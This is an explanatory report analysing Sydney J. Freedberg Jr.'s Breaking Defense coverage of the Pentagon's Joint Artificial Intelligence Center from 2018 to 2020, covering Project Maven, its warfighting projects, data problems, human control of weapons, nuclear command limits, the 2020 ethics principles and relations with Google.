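# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018–2020

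## What was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and how did Freedberg cover it?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") was the US Defense Department's first central office for putting artificial intelligence into military use. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan created it with a memo on June 27, 2018, and the department folded it into a larger office in 2022. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general who shared Patrick Shanahan's surname. The center's job was to get AI tools to military users quickly and to supply data and software that the rest of the department could build on. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps (the services) held most of the budgets and programs, so the center depended heavily on their cooperation.

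Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. reported on the center for Breaking Defense, a trade news site in Washington. According to his author page, he began covering defense at *National Journal* magazine in 1997, has written for Breaking Defense since 2011 and was deputy editor for the site's first decade, focusing particularly on the Army. He is now a contributing editor on AI, robotics, cyber and related technology.

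Breaking Defense began in 2011 as AOL Defense, and the publisher Breaking Media bought it two years later, according to Small Wars Journal. By its own description, it writes for military, political and industry decision-makers. Its brochure for advertisers, *2024 Media Information* (2024), reports 750,000 visits a month and 60,000 subscribers to the daily newsletter, though these are the publisher's own figures and postdate the coverage of the center by several years. The brochure also shows that the site makes its money by offering "defense marketers" access to leaders in the field. Freedberg's readers therefore included many of the people he wrote about and companies that hoped to sell to them.

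### The memo of June 27, 2018

Freedberg's colleague Paul McLeary probably wrote Breaking Defense's first report on the center, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*. Later citations credit it to him and date it June 29, 2018. Breaking Defense posted the full memo with the story, and in *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub*, its competitor C4ISRNET acknowledged working from that copy. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed the order to reporters on July 2, according to *Deasy directed to establish Pentagon's Joint AI Center* (Doubleday, 2018).

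Patrick Shanahan placed the center under Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, whose responsibilities included information technology, cybersecurity and communications. Deasy had 30 days to propose a first list of National Mission Initiatives (later just "mission initiatives"), groups of closely related AI projects that the center would run with the services and other commands. The first were to start within 90 days. Breaking Defense noted that this deadline fell three days before the fiscal year ended, and that moving money to the center in either 2018 or 2019 might require Congress to act.

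According to the law firm Covington (2018), the memo gave the center four tasks. Besides the mission initiatives, the center was to build a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools and expertise for the whole department, work with industry and other partners, and help write standards for developing AI.

The services also had to "coordinate" with Deasy on every AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, a threshold the department would review annually. Breaking Defense overstated this as "oversight over almost all service and defense agency AI efforts". Smaller projects stayed with the services, and Jack Shanahan told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that coordination gave the center no control over how the services ran or funded the larger ones. In the same testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), he said he expected the services to begin using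 common tools, testing methods and data practices.

It is also hard to tell how many projects the rule covered. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a contractor's claim that the department had believed it had 38 AI programs until his company's audit found 593. Neither count included costs, so the share above $15 million is unknown. Google's first contract on Project Maven, the best-known military AI project of the time, was worth $9 million and on its own would have fallen below the threshold.

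The memo left Mike Griffin, the undersecretary for research and engineering, in an odd position. In April 2018 he had said that his office was considering how to structure the new center, which would include parts of the intelligence community, according to *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (Doubleday, 2018). By the end of June the center was under Deasy. Griffin would "continue to promote" new AI technology, but Breaking Defense could find no clearly specified role for him in the center and did not explain how he had lost his earlier one.

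Jack Shanahan later told the senators that the center would field technology that was nearly ready, while Griffin's organization would handle basic research and longer-term work, and that the two would share what they learned. Responsibility for military AI shifted in August 2025, when another deputy secretary moved the center's successor under the research undersecretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

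### First reactions

Breaking Defense soon updated its story with comments from outside experts. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary and one of the Pentagon's leading advocates of AI, called the center "a welcome first step" in response to Chinese and Russian plans. But he called the initial funding "quite modest" and said the department had taken too long, since the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended an AI center nearly a year and a half earlier. GovAI's *JAIC* dates the board's recommendation to October 2016, which would make the delay about twenty months. Work was deputy secretary for part of that time.

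Larry Lewis, who directed a center on autonomy and AI at the research organization CNA, was more enthusiastic ("This is a big deal") and more specific. He thought the shared foundation was what the department most lacked. The military collected a great deal of surveillance data but did not keep all of it, and often stored what it kept in formats that machine learning could not easily use. He also liked the memo's early mention of ethics and safety. He saw it as an advantage that the plan was "not an overly centralized process", since the center would supply tools and focus and the services would use them. This could equally have worried him, because an office that only supplies tools depends on others to use them.

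Lewis had doubts about Griffin's unclear role and about industry. He argued that a Chinese company could not refuse its government as Google had just refused the Pentagon, so the United States would find it harder to draw on its commercial strength. Two other analysts added to the comparison, Sam Bendett on Russia and Elsa Kania on China, and Freedberg presented the center as part of an "emerging AI arms race". All four experts came from Washington's defense policy world. Freedberg quoted nobody from the services, whose cooperation the plan required, and none of the Google employees who had objected to military AI.

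The story also changed in smaller ways. A blog's copy of the first version, Asymmetric Dialogue's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), calls the deputy secretary "Paul" Shanahan and has Work saying that Google cooperated with "all aspects" of the Chinese government on AI. The updated version corrects the name and changes "all aspects" to "elements". A note at the top mentions the added analysis but neither of these changes.

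### Project Maven and Google

Work had launched Project Maven in 2017, while he was still deputy secretary. Its narrow task was to use machine learning to detect and classify objects in drone surveillance video, which analysts could not watch fast enough. But Jack Shanahan, who led the project from April 2017 to December 2018, wanted it to be the "spark" for AI across the department, according to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*.

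*Pentagon's AI Problem Is 'Dirty' Data* (Breaking Defense, November 2019), an interview with Jack Shanahan, is the best account of Maven's difficulties in Freedberg's coverage. Maven's algorithms learned from images that people had already labeled. The team expected to have plenty of material because the military had tens of thousands of hours of video from real missions. But much of it was on tapes that someone had to collect, and the military had discarded other footage after a set time. Civilian image libraries were no substitute, because algorithms trained on clean pictures failed in smoke, haze and cloud. Rare objects also caused errors, and Shanahan said that "we may not have had enough camel imagery."

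Labeling was slow because only US nationals with security clearances could work on the sensitive video, and the project never got as many government analysts as it needed. The work continued after the software was in use. Shanahan told Freedberg that users became "cynical and disillusioned" if six months passed without an update.

Google was Maven's original contractor. Its employees objected that the military could use the company's AI to find targets for lethal drone strikes, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. Work answered that the same analysis could save lives, for instance by preventing strikes that would harm bystanders. The dispute influenced the center from the start. Covington linked it to the Defense Innovation Board's new assignment to help draft ethical principles for military AI. Google later worked with the center, as Freedberg reported in 2020.

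In the memo, Patrick Shanahan wrote that Maven "will be transitioned to the JAIC". Breaking Defense took this to mean that Maven would be the first mission initiative. The passage Covington quotes is somewhat less firm, listing Maven among the groups that Deasy should consult. The move seems never to have been completed. Jack Shanahan's March 2019 testimony comes closest to describing it, placing "Project Maven's efforts" under an initiative called Perception, but he also treated Maven as a separate program from which the center was learning. Eight months later, Freedberg wrote that a support office in Tampa, set up for Maven, "now helps JAIC as well", which suggests that the two were still separate organizations.

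Jack Shanahan brought Project Maven's method with him to the JAIC. "Project Maven became the basis for what we did in the JAIC," he told a class in 2020 (Blank, 2020, *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*). He meant mixing engineers, designers and buyers on the same teams, signing contracts quickly, and releasing a minimum viable product early, which is a first version with only the basic functions that its users then help to improve.

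### The directors

The center had no permanent director for its first months. In December 2018, Tucker (2018) reported in the Defense One article *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center* that Jack Shanahan would get the job, citing officials. Shanahan's official biography dates the appointment to that month. He retired from the Air Force in 2020 and handed over on June 1 to Nand Mulchandani, who served as acting director until Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over on October 1. Mulchandani stayed on as the center's chief technology officer until March 2022.

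### Freedberg's sources and method

An index page at Breaking Defense lists about a dozen of Freedberg's stories on the center and related subjects such as cloud computing. He drew on press briefings, conference remarks, documents and one exclusive interview, so most of what he reported about the center came from its leaders, speaking on the record.

Freedberg covered a 2019 Pentagon briefing differently from his competitor Inside Defense, which led with a "marquee program" to use AI in combat operations. His article for Breaking Defense, *Joint AI Chief*, focused on how good the software has to be before troops get it. He began with a remark from the week before by Gen. Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, that Maven was still learning "like your three-year-old". He followed it with Jack Shanahan's reply that Holmes was right and that users had known they were getting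 a prototype. Freedberg also raised the question of when commanders would have the new tools. "It's a little hard to say," Shanahan answered, because the project had received no money that year.

Freedberg put his own opinions between the quotations, usually in a sentence or two. Some explain, as when he wrote that readers worried about killer robots should instead picture "a virtual staff officer", though he allowed that armed swarms might be an exception. Others take a side. After Shanahan said that Maven's first version had delivered 50 to 60 percent of the goal, Freedberg added that a 50 percent solution is "still vastly better than nothing". Whether it is depends on the use, because a mediocre detector can help an analyst who checks every alert but may leave a commander who trusts it worse off than having none.

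The figure changed between articles. In the November interview, Freedberg wrote that Shanahan had admitted Maven's accuracy "was initially about 50-50". Reaching half of a program's goal is different from getting half of its identifications right, and if the accuracy figure is based on the one about the goal, it is a mistake.

That interview took place in Shanahan's office in Crystal City, Virginia, and it is the most detailed of the articles on how military AI gets built. Nearly all of its material comes from Shanahan. Freedberg wrote that Maven had "mostly" solved its problems, and the only evidence against this is one sentence about Holmes's distrust. The article includes no analysts who used the software and no one who labeled the video.

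He was warier of documents. When the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study that the center had commissioned, the summary above his story said the study "unsurprisingly" recommended more power for the center.

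## What did Jack Shanahan want the center to build, and what limits did he set?

Jack Shanahan told reporters at the Pentagon on August 30, 2019, that the center had started with projects unlikely to kill anyone if they went wrong and would turn to combat in fiscal 2020, which began that October. He said everyone who had advised him on starting an AI program had told him to "start small, prove it" and expand after gaining some expertise and credibility.

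### The early mission initiatives

The predictive maintenance project looked for early signs of strain in H-60 helicopter engines so that mechanics could fix them before they failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020*, Deasy said earlier in 2019 that the project had sent its first algorithm, meant to deal with the effects of sand on Black Hawk engines, to the Army and US Special Operations Command. A disaster relief project used image analysis like Maven's to map wildfires and floods. In cybersecurity, the center worked on detecting attacks, monitoring users and mapping networks. It was also planning a health project with the military's surgeons general to search medical records, classify medical images and help prevent suicide.

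Freedberg noted in Breaking Defense that none of the early projects served lethal missions, which helped the center start quietly after the Google protest over Maven. The projects were "low risk" in the sense that they were unlikely to kill the wrong people, but monitoring users and searching health records for signs of suicide can do other kinds of harm. Freedberg did not mention information operations, the military's term for efforts to influence or deceive an adversary, which are also on the magazine's list of current work.

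The center's big project for 2020 was "AI for maneuver and fires" ("fires" are artillery, missile and air strikes). Inside Defense called it the center's first publicly acknowledged work on tools for direct use in war. Commanders get sometimes conflicting information from many separate computer systems, and their staffs often reconcile it by hand with spreadsheets and sticky notes. Shanahan wanted the new software to solve this problem by combining intelligence, sensor data and the positions of friendly units into a single picture.

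Shanahan also wanted faster fire support, the artillery and air strikes that troops call for by radio. His team had just obtained tens of thousands of records of such calls from Iraq and Afghanistan. By December he was describing this work as one of the center's "lower consequence missions", according to *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle* (Groll, 2019). That is a strange label for software that speeds up artillery strikes, since a wrong coordinate could kill the soldiers who called for them.

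Shanahan argued that AI would also save lives. During the 1991 Gulf War, he told reporters, someone in one of his former squadrons fired a radar-seeking missile at what looked like an Iraqi air defense unit. It was an American Patriot battery, and the missile killed US soldiers. Shanahan was "convinced" that AI would have prevented this. It might have, but only if the aircraft's software had the locations of American batteries, and the center had not yet solved the problem of connecting that kind of information.

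### The case for an unfinished product

Shanahan planned to release the new tools as Maven was released, starting with a minimum viable product. Maven's first version, which he put at "50 to 60 percent" of its goal, reached troops in December 2017, and monthly upgrades followed. A second major version was going out as he spoke, and he expected a third in 2020.

Shanahan mainly argued that users wanted the software and could improve it. About a week before the briefing, he said, special operations staff had been "pounding the tables" for Maven's tools, knowing they were imperfect and offering to find the faults. Freedberg contrasted this with the Pentagon's usual habit of testing everything exhaustively before troops use it. Freedberg thought quick trial and error suited software especially well because, unlike an experimental jet, it "generally doesn't kill you when it crashes". That reasoning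 is weaker for targeting software, which can contribute to deaths even when it works normally.

Gen. Mike Holmes complained that someone still had to check Maven's answers ("car, car, car, not car"), as a parent would for a three-year-old. Breaking Defense's *Air Combat Commander Doesn’t Trust Project Maven’s Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and a second account posted by George Washington University give the remark in nearly the same words. Holmes did not object to AI in general. The Air Force already used it for predictive maintenance, where commercial airlines had tested it thoroughly.

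Shanahan and Holmes disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Intelligence officials liked Maven because it took over some of the tedious work of watching video, while Holmes asked whether he could trust it without a human check. Neither Breaking Defense article includes an error rate, which would have helped readers judge. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, the current platform, and that a Pentagon official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war.

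### The five warfighting projects

By the time of Freedberg's interview in November 2019, the plan for combat had become five projects, which he listed in Breaking Defense:

- Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) was a pilot project for linking all the services in one network, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.
- Autonomous Ground Reconnaissance and Surveillance would extend Maven's kind of analysis to more types of scout drone and to ground robots. The software would point out possible threats so that nobody had to watch every frame.
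- The Operations Center Cognitive Assistant would start by turning spoken radio calls for air and artillery strikes into target data, in seconds instead of minutes.
- Sensor to Shooter would shorten the time needed to find possible targets, rank them and present them to a human, who would decide what to do.
- Dynamic and Deliberate Targeting would work out which aircraft should strike a target, with which weapons and along which flight path. Freedberg compared it to Uber matching a passenger with a driver.

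The August plan included "autonomous and swarming systems", but the November list does not mention swarms. Freedberg did not comment on the change.

Together, the last two projects would automate much of the work before and after the decision to strike. Shanahan assured Freedberg that humans would still make "the big decisions about weapons employment", but he did not say which decisions software could make. Even when a person decides, the software shapes the choice by ranking the targets and preparing a plan for hitting them.

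### Dirty data

All five projects depended on data, and Shanahan could not think of any military data that was "really truly AI-ready". He disliked the popular comparison of data to oil and preferred to compare it to mineral ore, because people have to remove the impurities and cannot substitute one kind for another. He had learned this from Project Maven.

After Maven's staff tracked down the tapes, they had to remove sensitive material and some extremely graphic scenes before contractors could work on the video. The images then had to be labeled, and Shanahan said Maven needed "tens of thousands, if not millions" of them. Maven hired contractors with security clearances because there were too few government analysts, whereas a commercial company could have sent the work overseas.

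Rare objects such as camels remained a problem even in a large collection. Freedberg imagined the software failing hundreds of times to identify the same lumpy shape seen from 10,000 feet.

Algorithms trained on ordinary video failed on infrared, which records heat and so makes the same truck look quite different. "We tried that," Shanahan said. The algorithms could also need more training when the landscape, weather, camera angle or altitude changed.

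Maven's software needed regular updates because things appeared in flight that were missing from its training and because an enemy could try to deceive it. By late 2019, updates were more frequent than a year earlier, but still far less frequent than the almost daily updates of some civilian software.

Maven was therefore only a partial model for the center. Other projects could use its method of releasing early and correcting constantly, but its labeled video was little help in interpreting radio calls or predicting engine failures. Each project had to find its own data and get permission to use it. Much of the data in weapons systems was proprietary, and Shanahan said unlocking it was harder than anyone had expected.

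Shanahan opposed imposing a single data standard on the whole department. He said the department already had more than a thousand, and every weapons system followed one or another of them, but nobody enforced them all. He also thought the data and its uses were too varied for one technical interface to suit everybody.

Shanahan preferred "lightweight" rules for metadata, the descriptions attached to data, such as when and where a sensor recorded it. Everyone would use a minimum set of tags, and each mission could add its own. He also wanted the managers who buy weapons to plan for a system's data as they plan for its hardware, and he wanted the department to agree on what "AI-ready" meant.

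Light rules take less work to follow, which helps an office with little power over the services. But if the old standards failed because nobody enforced them, new metadata rules could fail for the same reason. Shanahan called the problem one of "policies and governance", and the center could only advise the services on those.

### Human control and arms control

Shanahan explained his limits most fully in a September 2019 speech at Georgetown University, which Freedberg covered in Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. He said he wanted AI in conventional weapons for competitive advantage and to "save lives and help deter war". The center would begin with narrow uses, such as a small quadcopter to help clear caves, and would test each one through experiments, simulations and wargames before producing it in quantity.

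Freedberg wrote that under the Pentagon's plans the final decision to use lethal force would "always remain in human hands". But in the next paragraph he reported that the Pentagon now preferred the phrase "human on the loop" to "human in the loop". In common usage, a person in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. Freedberg attributed the change partly to the need for almost instant responses in areas like cyber defense. If a weapon can act before its supervisor does, the human no longer makes the final decision in the ordinary sense, and Freedberg did not reconcile this with his earlier statement.

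Freedberg reported two objections to human control, without naming anyone who held them. Hawkish skeptics thought that stopping to ask permission could cripple American robots against less restrained Russian or Chinese ones. Dovish skeptics thought that human control would be too easy to bypass. Shanahan had strengthened the hawks' case in August, when he said that decisions against an equal opponent might have to come in "seconds and microseconds". No human can approve a strike in a microsecond. The doves could also use his remark, since a commander under such pressure would have a strong reason to let the machine go ahead.

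Shanahan also refused to use the term "arms control" for AI. He found it unhelpful because AI is "largely a commercial technology", and he wanted to start with international rules and norms of behavior. Freedberg pointed out that norms do not bind the United States the way formal arms control does.

Shanahan's reason works better against a treaty on AI as a whole, which would have to cover ordinary business software, than against a treaty on particular weapons. Freedberg blurs this distinction in his two articles. In August he said the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but in September he said it wanted to ban "all AI weapons", which would be far broader.

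### Nuclear weapons

Shanahan told the Georgetown audience that they would find "no stronger proponent" of military AI, but that he paused at nuclear command and control. An article on the website War on the Rocks had recently called for an American "dead hand", after the Soviet system designed to order a nuclear launch automatically if the country's leaders were dead. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" Shanahan said. This limit did not affect the center's own work, since it had no part in modernizing the nuclear command system.

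After retiring, Shanahan (2025) still insisted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that humans must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but he no longer thought this was enough. He wrote that AI could influence the decision indirectly, through the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks that inform a president, and gave Maven's image recognition as an example. An error in one system could spread to others, and people under pressure might trust the result too much. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they saw. He also worried about language models that help write intelligence assessments and AI agents that act with little supervision.

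He wanted detailed studies of these connections, and he wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He still thought some uses, such as work on warhead safety, were valuable and carried little risk.

His view of diplomacy had softened too. He welcomed the nonbinding understanding Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches, and he listed "arms control dialogues" among the places where governments could discuss the subject.

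Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a public debate on similar issues in January 2025. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, favored using AI to analyze warning data. She argued that a long-range missile arrives within half an hour, so faster analysis would give the president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who had led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, answered that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. This resembles the camel problem, except that nobody can collect the missing examples.

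### The ethics principles

On February 24, 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for all of the department's AI, whether or not it was for combat. The Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months on the recommendations behind them. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording:

- Responsible: staff will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
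- Equitable: the department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff will understand the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system will have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department will design systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and shut down systems that behave in unintended ways.

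At that day's press conference, Freedberg told the officials that this was "awfully vague" and asked when troops, civil servants and contractors would get detailed guidance on what they must and must not do. Deasy gave no date, according to Freedberg's Breaking Defense article *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. He said Esper's signature had been the first step and the department was now on the second, explaining what the principles meant. Shanahan said the principles were broad because technology changes and the department did not want to put "handcuffs" on itself. He admitted that the 15-month study had in some ways been "the easy part".

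The center was to coordinate the next stage, and Shanahan had already hired someone to lead an ethics subcommittee. Future contracts would include "non-obligatory language" encouraging companies to consider the principles without requiring them to follow any. Shanahan also said the department might have to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Freedberg added that the directive had "gaping loopholes", but he did not describe them. The directive requires reviews for some systems and does not ban autonomous weapons, so PBS overstated the policy when it reported that it "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons".

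Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", meaning ethical language adopted largely for show. She objected in particular to the word "appropriate", which people could interpret in many ways. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, wrote that only the "governable" principle dealt with autonomous weapons that might act in unintended and lethal ways, and that the department had barely begun to apply the principles while it was buying AI-enabled weapons at top speed.

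Some of Shanahan's remarks support Suchman's suspicion. He thought that Maven might have had "a different outcome" with Google if the principles had existed three years earlier, though he insisted that the department would have adopted them whatever the technology industry thought. Still, the principles had some content. An inspector can check whether a system has defined uses and a way to shut it down, but would find it much harder to check whether someone used an "appropriate" level of judgment. The principles contain no firmer requirement for human control over the use of force.

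The principles were still official policy in 2026, but a January strategy defined responsible AI to include using models without restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

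## What changed when Nand Mulchandani took over?

The center mostly continued its existing work after Nand Mulchandani became acting director on June 1, 2020. Under Jack Shanahan, it had already turned toward combat projects, reorganized itself around products and secured a contract worth up to $800 million. Mulchandani's most visible contribution was defending this work in public and arguing that the technology industry now supported it.

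He had spent about 25 years in that industry, mostly at startups, and his last job there was as a vice president of the software firm Citrix, according to Defense Daily. He joined the center in 2019 as its first official chief technology officer, according to JAIC (2022). Shanahan said that Mulchandani "transformed the organization from the moment he showed up", which would mean his influence began well before June 2020. He was only a temporary director because the Pentagon wanted a three-star officer in the permanent post.

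Mulchandani thought of AI as ordinary software. In September, he told reporters that AI is "just tech" and that the Department of Defense had to get good at buying and running software on a large scale, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020).

### The March 2020 reorganization

The center reorganized in March because it had outgrown its "start-up" identity, according to JAIC (2020). But in May, Mulchandani described the new structure to the technology news site VentureBeat largely in startup terms. He said the center would choose projects much as venture capitalists choose young companies, and deal with the rest of the military as a software firm's sales team deals with customers.

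Each product now had a manager, who found out what users needed, wrote the specifications and worked with the engineers. A separate missions team, led by colonels, supplied the military knowledge. Mulchandani said no other organization in the Pentagon had product managers.

His example was Project Salus, which predicted supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The center showed a first version to US Northern Command and the National Guard after seven or eight days, and they were puzzled by how unfinished it looked. Mulchandani cheerfully described this kind of first version as "a bare bones product that barely works". The team had a working prototype within two months.

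This was Shanahan's minimum viable product approach again, but faster. Maven had taken about eight months to get its first version to troops, though it also had to find and label classified video.

### The July 8 press conference

Mulchandani gave his first Pentagon press conference on July 8, and Freedberg covered it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020). MeriTalk listed the center's six mission initiatives as joint warfighting, warfighter health, business process transformation, threat reduction and protection, joint logistics (including predictive maintenance) and joint information warfare.

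Freedberg reported that spending on warfighting that fiscal year was "roughly greater" than spending on the other five combined. The phrase is vague and he gave no dollar figures, but the reported spending fits the plan Shanahan had announced in August 2019. But by early 2021, the center was turning from warfighting projects to data and development tools, according to Munoz's *JAIC shifts focus to data management tools, infrastructure*.

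Freedberg left out information warfare, the newest of the six, which also covered cyber operations. VentureBeat reported that Mulchandani saw "huge potential for using AI in offensive capabilities" there, such as finding weak points in networks, but declined to give specific examples.

### The Booz Allen Hamilton contract

Freedberg wrote that the center had awarded its warfighting contract to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton in June. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, had announced the five-year, $800 million order on May 18, with a statement from Shanahan as director (GSA, 2020). Freedberg probably took his date from the company's June 10 announcement (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2020). The error matters a little because it moves the contract from Shanahan's time to Mulchandani's.

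The $800 million was a ceiling. Mulchandani told reporters that it exceeded the center's budget for the next few years and that the center would not spend it all, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020). By April 2025, two weeks before the order was due to end, the government had committed $443.2 million, according to the contract database HigherGov.

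Booz Allen was to label and prepare data, develop AI products, fit them into existing military systems and manage other companies' work. Col. Brad Boyd, the center's director of joint warfighting, said the center had only 172 people and would otherwise be running about 50 contracts itself, according to *The Pentagon's $800M Effort to Embed AI In Decisions in 'All Tiers'* (Boyd, 2020; no relation). Mulchandani told VentureBeat that he wanted the firm to find the best technology available and make it work on drones and other equipment in the field, and that he was not relying on it to build all of the AI. The arrangement saved the center's staff a lot of paperwork, but it also gave one contractor considerable influence over which companies' products the center saw.

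### The fire-support assistant

Freedberg's main example of the warfighting work was the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which the center was developing with an Army communications office and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. It grew out of the plan Shanahan described in 2019 to turn spoken radio calls into target data.

When troops request artillery or air support, their messages reach a command post along with many others. The staff there coordinate the response largely by reading messages on computers. On one operator's screen, Mulchandani said, "there's literally 10 to 15 different chat windows all moving at the same time". The assistant would use natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with ordinary writing and speech, to condense and structure these messages and highlight the most important. A person would then decide what to do.

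Freedberg thought the technology was promising because online advertisers had invested heavily in it. He also reported Mulchandani's argument that the military's rigid, thoroughly documented procedures are easier to automate than improvised ones. Both points are reasonable, but an advertiser has far less to lose than a soldier when software misreads a message. Freedberg's article contains no error rates and no comments from anyone who had tried the assistant. Vergun (2020) reported in *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* that in September the center was still developing an "operations cognitive assistant" for commanders.

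Mulchandani stressed that "there's still a human sitting in front of a screen who's actually being assisted". Having a person there protects against software that fires on its own, but it protects less well against software that sorts messages badly, because an operator who relies on the highlighted messages may never read an urgent call that the software ranked low.

### How different was it from Maven?

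Freedberg acknowledged that this kind of AI could help commanders pick targets, which was one of the things that had upset Google's employees about Maven. But he saw "a crucial difference". Maven analyzed surveillance video, and Mulchandani said that object recognition was still not ready for use on a large scale. Much of the new work analyzed language instead. (Eight months earlier, Freedberg had written that Maven's problems were "mostly" solved.)

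The fire-support assistant does differ from Maven, but Freedberg focused on the type of data, which matters less than who finds the target. Maven's software searched video for possible targets, while the assistant would process requests from troops who had already found one. Someone who objects to helping the military kill people more efficiently would have little reason to care about either difference.

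The contrast also does not hold for the warfighting program as a whole. Boyd said the center hoped to use computer vision, among other things, to act faster than an enemy, and that long-range fires were another main line of work. In June, officials said the center was studying where to aim a laser on an enemy vehicle to do the most damage, according to C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence systems need checks and balances throughout development* (2020).

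By September Mulchandani himself was describing a system that would join the two kinds of work. He wanted to connect platforms "end to end" so that a commander could see the intelligence and act on it, according to SDQuebec's *How does the Pentagon’s AI center plan to give the military* (2020). Maven was moving in the same direction. Breaking Defense reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had turned to Maven to help speed up strike planning, which was traditionally done 24 to 72 hours ahead.

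### The argument over "lethal" AI

At the July press conference, a reporter asked whether Shanahan had said, shortly before retiring, that the military was about to test its first "lethal" AI. Mulchandani answered that many of the center's products would go into weapons systems, but "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems". He added that a flagship warfighting product was going into testing and would remain under human control.

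Mulchandani had answered a slightly different question. Almost all weapons are lethal without being autonomous. Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon’s artificial intelligence efforts* (2020) includes a remark Freedberg left out, in which Mulchandani said he did not want to "start straying into issues around autonomy and lethality versus lethality itself".

Freedberg moved directly from the flagship product to the fire-support assistant with the words "for example", so readers could easily take the two projects to be one. He concluded that the assistant was "lethal" only in the "buzzwordy" Pentagon sense of helping troops fight better. C4ISRNET treated the projects separately, reporting that Mulchandani called the flagship "very tactical edge AI", meaning that it would run close to the fighting, but did not name it. VentureBeat reported that one of the center's first lethal AI projects was entering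 testing.

Freedberg's reassurance may therefore have been about the wrong project. The Pentagon's own wording had also raised the question. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, called the warfighting effort the center's "first lethality project", and a spokesman said it might include targeting (Rivers, 2020, *JAIC to Launch ‘Joint Warfighting’ AI Lethality Effort; Dana Deasy Comments*).

### Google and the claim of "overwhelming support"

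Google had begun mending relations with the Pentagon before Mulchandani took over. In November 2019 Google's senior vice president for global affairs, Kent Walker, shared a stage with Shanahan and Eric Schmidt, the company's former chairman, who by then led the Defense Innovation Board. "We're eager to do more," Walker said. Freedberg called the event "an unlikely lovefest" in Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*.

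Walker described Google's withdrawal from Maven as a "reset" over one contract while the company wrote its own AI principles. Google was now working with the center on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, but still refused to work on weapons. Shanahan praised Google's work on Maven and blamed the public misunderstanding partly on the company's initial reluctance to discuss its role. He also said some of the project's engineers had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues.

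None of those colleagues was on the panel, but Freedberg supplied some of the missing criticism. When Shanahan insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", Freedberg pointed out that its analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. He also recalled that human rights activists and Google's own staff had been angry about a censored search engine for China.

Mulchandani went further in July 2020, claiming "overwhelming support and interest" from the industry and contracts with "all of the major tech and AI companies", including Google. Freedberg put the claim in his headline. He thought Mulchandani was better placed than Shanahan to persuade Silicon Valley. That is plausible, but Freedberg quoted no company or employee to show that Mulchandani had succeeded.

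In May 2020, Google won a Pentagon contract for Anthos, its software for managing several cloud services. Another Pentagon office had arranged the contract, and Mulchandani told VentureBeat it was separate from the center's own platform. An analysis by the group Tech Inquiry found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large firms held thousands of contracts with the Pentagon and federal law enforcement. According to Tadjdeh (2020), in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out*, Mulchandani said in October that the center was working directly with Google on health and other products, and invited his interviewer to "name an AI vendor".

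All this supports the claim that large firms would sell to the Pentagon, but it shows very little about their employees. The Google projects that anyone named were in areas like health care, where few people had objected.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the agreement does not oblige the Pentagon to comply.

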